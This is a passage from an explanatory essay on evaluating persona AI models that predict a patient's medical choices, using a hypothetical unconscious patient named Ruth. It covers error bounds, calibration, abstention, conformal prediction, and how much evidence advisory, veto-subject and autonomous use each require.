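Sixty decisions without an error therefore put an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, and about 300 put it at 1%. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A subgroup's bound must be calculated from its own decisions. If only 20 of 300 error-free decisions are by widows over 70, the bound for those widows is about 14%.

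A single error raises the requirement sharply:

| Errors observed | Decisions needed for a 5% bound | Decisions needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The test needs fewer trials if less certainty is acceptable. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure give 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

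The persona model trained on patients' dilemmas got 11 of 60 choices wrong, falling far short of this standard. If patients made their likelier choice 95% of the time, even a model that always predicted that choice would have less than a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right.

Finding no errors also means little if nobody looked hard enough for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a drug trial that reports "no events" check how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. If a persona model predicts that a patient will have surgery, and the patient signs the consent form but cancels two days before the operation, the error will be counted only if someone is still checking.

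Ruth couldn't supply enough serious decisions herself, because at one every two years, 60 would take 120 years. They also wouldn't be independent, since someone who has had one hip replaced already knows a good deal about what a second replacement involves.

Running her model many times on the same few decisions wouldn't solve this. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

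*variance = (variance between decisions + run-to-run variance ÷ runs per decision) ÷ number of decisions*

Running the model more times on the same decisions reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a model matches the person in 90% of runs on half of all decisions and in 50% of runs on the other half. Running it 100 times on each of ten decisions gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points in its estimated accuracy. Running it once on each of 100 decisions reduces the standard error to 4.6 points and takes a tenth of the computing.

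### What other people's decisions can show

Ruth couldn't make enough high-stakes decisions in a lifetime to test the method, but three hundred patients can in a few months. Pooling their decisions measures how often the method is wrong for patients like them. It can also reveal warning signs, such as more errors for patients who left few letters or had recently lost a spouse.

A low average error rate can hide people for whom the method fails. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 40% of the time for the rest. Its average error rate is 5.8%, which isn't close to the rate for either group. A large test may find what the patients in the second group have in common if researchers measure it, but they may never think to measure a trait such as writing cheerfully about things one dreads.

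If Ruth's model had correctly predicted 19 of her last 20 minor choices, her family might trust it more about the operation. The pooled test can check whether that trust is reasonable by comparing each patient's score on minor choices with the result on the serious one. Unless the two are related, the model's record on holidays and hearing aids would be weak evidence that it can predict her choice about surgery.

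Wang and colleagues point out that carrying a correction from one group to another also requires assuming that the groups overlap and that predictions relate to answers in the same way in both. When they applied a correction from one sample to another, they couldn't check the accuracy of the corrected result because nobody in the second sample had answered the questions.

The bound on errors has the same weakness. It assumes that the next case is drawn from the same population as the test cases. All the patients in the clinic were awake and had time to think, whereas Ruth is unconscious and her family must decide soon. Testing 3,000 clinic patients instead of 300 would tighten the bound for clinic patients but wouldn't make it apply to her. Researchers could give more weight to patients who resemble Ruth in age and health, but weighting can't account for circumstances that none of the patients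 shared. The test can't include anyone in Ruth's condition, because it requires people to choose.

### Confidence and the option to decline

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Among patients with a predicted 80% chance of accepting, about 80% should accept. Ranking predictions from most to least reliable is a separate ability, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes. A model whose confidence was always 20 points too high could still rank its predictions correctly.

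Ranking makes abstention possible. A model that declines its least certain cases answers fewer questions but should make fewer errors on those it answers. Coverage is the share it answers. Suppose a persona model predicts 200 decisions, with these invented results:

| Minimum confidence to answer | Decisions answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 30% | 3 | 5.0% | 12% |
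| 85% | 120 | 60% | 15 | 12.5% | 19% |
| 70% | 170 | 85% | 32 | 18.8% | 24% |
| None | 200 | 100% | 47 | 23.5% | 29% |

If the hospital will tolerate an error rate of 20%, a minimum confidence of 70% may be too low. The observed error rate at that minimum is 18.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes answering as many questions as possible while keeping the upper bound on the error rate within the target. Here that means a minimum confidence of 85%, which leaves 40% of the decisions to humans. Researchers should then check this minimum on new patients, because they chose it to fit these ones.

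Abstention helped only modestly in a real experiment. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 online workers with GPT-4o and let them answer survey questions only when the model's confidence was above 75%. The twins answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale, about a fifth lower than the 1.22 across all questions. The average error on the questions they skipped works out at about 1.48, so the model's confidence did give some indication of its accuracy.

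A model's stated confidence may be less useful than a confidence score calculated from its token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence scored about 0.56 and a measure based on its token probabilities scored 0.62. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stick with its answer than whether the answer was right.

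More information about a person can also make a model more confident in wrong predictions. Longer interviews had this effect in two of the three topics that Li and colleagues studied, where the model predicted how people's views would change. A tester should therefore check calibration separately at each distance from the data. The tester should also check which people the model makes no prediction for. If it answers confidently only for patients who accept, its error rate could look excellent even though every patient who refuses is referred to a human.

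### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which requires past decisions not used to build or tune the model.

Suppose the clinic has 99 of these. For each one, the researchers subtract from 1 the probability the model gave to the patient's actual choice, so more surprising choices get higher scores. They take the 90th lowest score, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new patient contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a patient a 75% chance of accepting, the set contains only "accept." If it gives a 60% chance, the set contains both "accept"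 and "refuse," which amounts to an abstention.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces more sets containing both answers. But the 90% figure applies to all patients together, and a set with both answers always contains the right one. If 60 of 100 patients get both answers and the other 40 get a single answer, ten of those single answers can be wrong while the overall figure is still 90%. A family given a single answer would then face a 25% chance of error, not 10%.

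The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to appear in any order. A new kind of case breaks this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the images changed, and also when only the frequency of each diagnosis changed. Similarly, a method calibrated in a clinic where most patients accept treatment could fail on a ward where most refuse it.

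Even when the setting doesn't change, the guarantee is only an average over cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering familiar cases while consistently failing on unfamiliar ones. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), no method can guarantee 90% for every individual case from limited data without strong assumptions.

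The damage from a change can be hard to foresee. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to eight business prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, aiming for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets would contain the right answer. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected the change in data in all eight tasks but didn't predict which ones would fail badly. Failures tended to be worse where a model relied heavily on a single piece of information, though Lee found this mainly in one family of statistical models. If Ruth's model gave the same forecast whenever the prompt mentioned her fear of care homes, her family would have a similar reason to worry.

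*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction in a personal digital twin, and its prediction sets contained the right answer 92% to 98% of the time. But those answers were traits in a person's profile, such as their level of extraversion, so the result doesn't show that the method's sets would contain a person's decision about an operation.

### Advising, acting subject to veto, and acting alone

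Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital may consider some worse than others. Suppose wrongly choosing surgery is three times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Over 100 patients, model A wrongly chooses surgery for eight and makes no other errors, for a weighted total of 24. Model B wrongly chooses surgery for three patients and wrongly refuses it for eleven, for a total of 20, so it does less harm despite making more errors. The researchers should set these weights before they see the results, preferably by asking patients, because otherwise they could pick weights that favour their model.

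How much evidence a model needs also depends on what it will be allowed to do. If it only advises a human, the test should measure the human's decisions. Researchers could show the model's forecast to a randomly chosen half of the relatives, then compare how often each group predicts the patient's choice correctly. A model less accurate than relatives could still help if it is right about patients they get wrong. But even an accurate model may not help if relatives ignore it, as they largely seemed to in the small trial of the dilemma-trained model. *LifeLong Digital Twin* similarly argues that medical forecasts must benefit patients as well as be accurate.

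If the model acts unless someone objects, the evidence has to show how well the person with the veto catches its errors. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 patients in 100. Attentive reviewers might catch six of the errors, but tired ones might catch only two. Reviewers may also be poor at guessing where a model will go wrong. In a survey in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people estimated how five experiments had changed the answers of humans and of their digital twins, and were more accurate about the humans. A test of this use should therefore plant known errors and count how many of them the reviewers catch under the time pressure they would face on the ward. The veto also protects Ruth less than most people, because she can't use it herself.

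A model that acts alone requires the strongest evidence because no one will catch its mistakes. Developers need to establish a low upper bound on serious errors for the exact decisions it will make, and show that it declines unfamiliar ones. They could meet that standard for small, frequent choices that people can undo, such as rescheduling appointments, where 300 decisions might take a few weeks to collect. Brunet's idea of a "delegate" fits this use: a partial clone that exists briefly to do one task and reports what it did before it ends. Grave decisions are much rarer, so the bound is hardest to establish for them.

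### Testing the model of Ruth

Suppose the clinic has run the test on 300 patients. The persona models correctly predicted the choices of 84% of them, relatives predicted 79%, and always guessing the most common choice was right for 75%. But for patients whose records never mentioned surgery, the models were right for only 72%, no better than guessing the most common choice. Ruth's model now gives a 70% chance that she would accept.

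Ruth's family could first run a generic persona of a 74-year-old retired teacher with the same diagnosis. If that persona gives 68%, almost none of the 70% comes from her letters.

They could also run a small test on Ruth's past decisions. Someone outside the family would list decisions recorded in her archive, such as her consent to a cataract operation, and remove everything written after each choice came up. The model and the granddaughter would then separately predict each decision, except those the granddaughter already knows about. Even if the model got all of 12 decisions right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 22%, and that bound would apply only to the kinds of decision Ruth wrote about.

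This evidence could justify using the model as one adviser among several, mainly to find letters that the family can read for themselves. It wouldn't justify letting the model decide, even with a veto, because neither test covers an urgent operation on someone who has never discussed one.

Even a much larger test couldn't show whether Ruth had changed her mind since her last letter, or whether she would have had a settled view at all. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) separates what testing can support from what remains an assumption when a digital twin simulates the same person under two conditions. For example, Ruth's model could simulate her choice with and without her daughter's offer of a room. Researchers could check whether patients' models predict the average effect of such an offer by making one to some patients and not to others. But each patient decides either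 with the offer or without it, so the test can't show whether the offer would have changed Ruth's own answer.
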